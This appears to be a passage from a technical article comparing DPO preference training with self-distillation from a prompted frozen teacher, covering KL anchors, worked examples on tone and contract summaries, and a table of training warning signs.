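Each step then takes a batch of pairs and a batch of ordinary answers, which the base model can write in advance. The anchor has no gradient at the start, so it doesn't slow early learning. For small changes, the KL grows with the square of the drift. If a word has probability 0.5, shifting its logit by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.005 nats, and shifting it by 0.4 gives about 0.02. The anchor's pull is therefore weak for small changes and strong for large ones, while DPO's gradient shrinks as the margins grow.

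DPO already keeps the base model or its stored scores, so the anchor only adds a pass over the ordinary text, with full distributions or a residual bucket. The anchor doesn't stop a chosen answer from losing probability on the training prompts. If the ordinary prompts include some on which behaviour should change, the two loss terms work against each other.

When Fisch and colleagues penalised the KL from the base model on their summarising task, drift and likelihood displacement both shrank. Zhang and colleagues added a KL term towards the larger teacher to their DPO loss, with uneven results; the lightly pruned Vicuna model scored lower on MT-Bench than it did with plain DPO. These are the closest tests, but neither measured whether a KL anchor on ordinary prompts would reduce DPO's drift to the level that Dhouib and colleagues reached with self-distillation. Such an anchor would probably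 help, given the one in Dhouib and colleagues' own loss.

### A test before training

Before choosing a target, a developer can write the best prompt they can for the wanted behaviour, sample answers with and without it, and have graders compare them. If the prompted answers are reliably better, the prompted base model can serve as the teacher, and training can stop when the student's output distributions match the teacher's. If graders can rank the model's answers but no prompt reliably produces the better kind, the information about what is better is only in the rankings, and the way to use it is to train on preference pairs.

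Some prompts fall in between and work, say, 70 per cent of the time. Self-distillation would copy the failures as well as the successes. If a grader gave successes a reward of 1 and β were 0.5, PBSD's formula would raise the target success rate to about 95 per cent. Yu and colleagues did not try this version, which requires real verdicts instead of the rule that the teacher always wins.

### Making a system prompt's tone permanent

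Suppose a company's system prompt asks for a warm, plain tone. Graders recognise the tone in 95 of 100 prompted answers, so the prompt passes the test. But the prompt also raises the share of answers that open by thanking the user from 10 to 40 per cent.

The developer uses the prompted base model as a frozen teacher, trains on the kinds of request users send, and adds an anchor to keep behaviour unchanged on tasks such as coding. Once the student matches the teacher, it thanks the user 40 per cent of the time, and further training does not raise that rate.

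Preference pairs would exaggerate the tone. If the preferred answer in each pair comes from the model with the prompt and the rejected one from the model without it, the implied reward is again the log-ratio of the two distributions. DPO measures its margin relative to the base model, so with unlimited pairs its optimum multiplies the prompt's effect on the log-odds by 1/β. At β = 1, the trained model matches the teacher exactly. At the common setting of β = 0.1, the effect is ten times too large, and practically every answer would open with thanks.

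After self-distillation, the company should also stop using the old system prompt. If the trained model still responds to the prompt as strongly as the base model did, using the two together would raise the share of answers with thanks from 40 to 80 per cent.

### Learning a preference the model does not yet show

Suppose a law firm wants contract summaries that put the most serious risk first. Its lawyers can tell which of two summaries does this better, but the judgement depends on the contract and can't be fully written down as an instruction. They prefer prompted summaries to unprompted ones only 53 per cent of the time, so a student that matched the prompted model perfectly would beat the original model only that often. Yet among eight summaries of the same contract, the lawyers usually agree on the best and the worst.

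Those two summaries make a useful pair, because the model wrote both and they differ in the way that matters. The firm should drop any contract whose eight summaries all share a fault, and record how the lawyers' votes split so that close calls get softer labels. It can then train the model for one pass, with a likelihood term and an anchor on ordinary prompts, and use the improved model to write the next set of summaries.

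Preference pairs can't easily teach a model something it almost never writes. If the right kind of summary has a base probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than all the others, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 raises its probability to only about 2 per cent. Eight samples from the base model would also almost never include one. The firm would then need to do supervised fine-tuning on summaries written by lawyers or a stronger model before training on any pairs.

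### Signs that should change the choice

Developers can't tell from either training loss whether the target was right, so they have to sample answers during training, grade them and measure drift on ordinary prompts.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation loss near zero, no better answers | The prompt doesn't alter the predictions that matter | Give the teacher feedback on each answer, or collect pairs |
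| Shorter answers and more failures on hard problems | The teacher has the solution in its prompt and expresses no doubt | Give the teacher less, or grade the student's own attempts |
| A trait stronger than the prompt ever produced | The teacher's weights follow the student's | Freeze the teacher |
| Growing margins, no better answers | The model is memorising labels | Stop, and collect fresh pairs |
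| Chosen answers less likely, and samples of a different kind | Likelihood displacement | Add a likelihood term and remove pairs that are too similar |
| Rising KL on ordinary prompts | Too little holds the model in place there | Add an anchor or strengthen it, or lower the learning rate |

The developer can also repeat the prompt test between rounds of preference training. In the law firm's case, the instruction that won 53 per cent of comparisons at the start might win 85 per cent after two rounds, because the model has learned what the lawyers mean by a serious risk. The prompted model can then serve as a frozen teacher, and further pairs are worth collecting only for contracts it still gets wrong.
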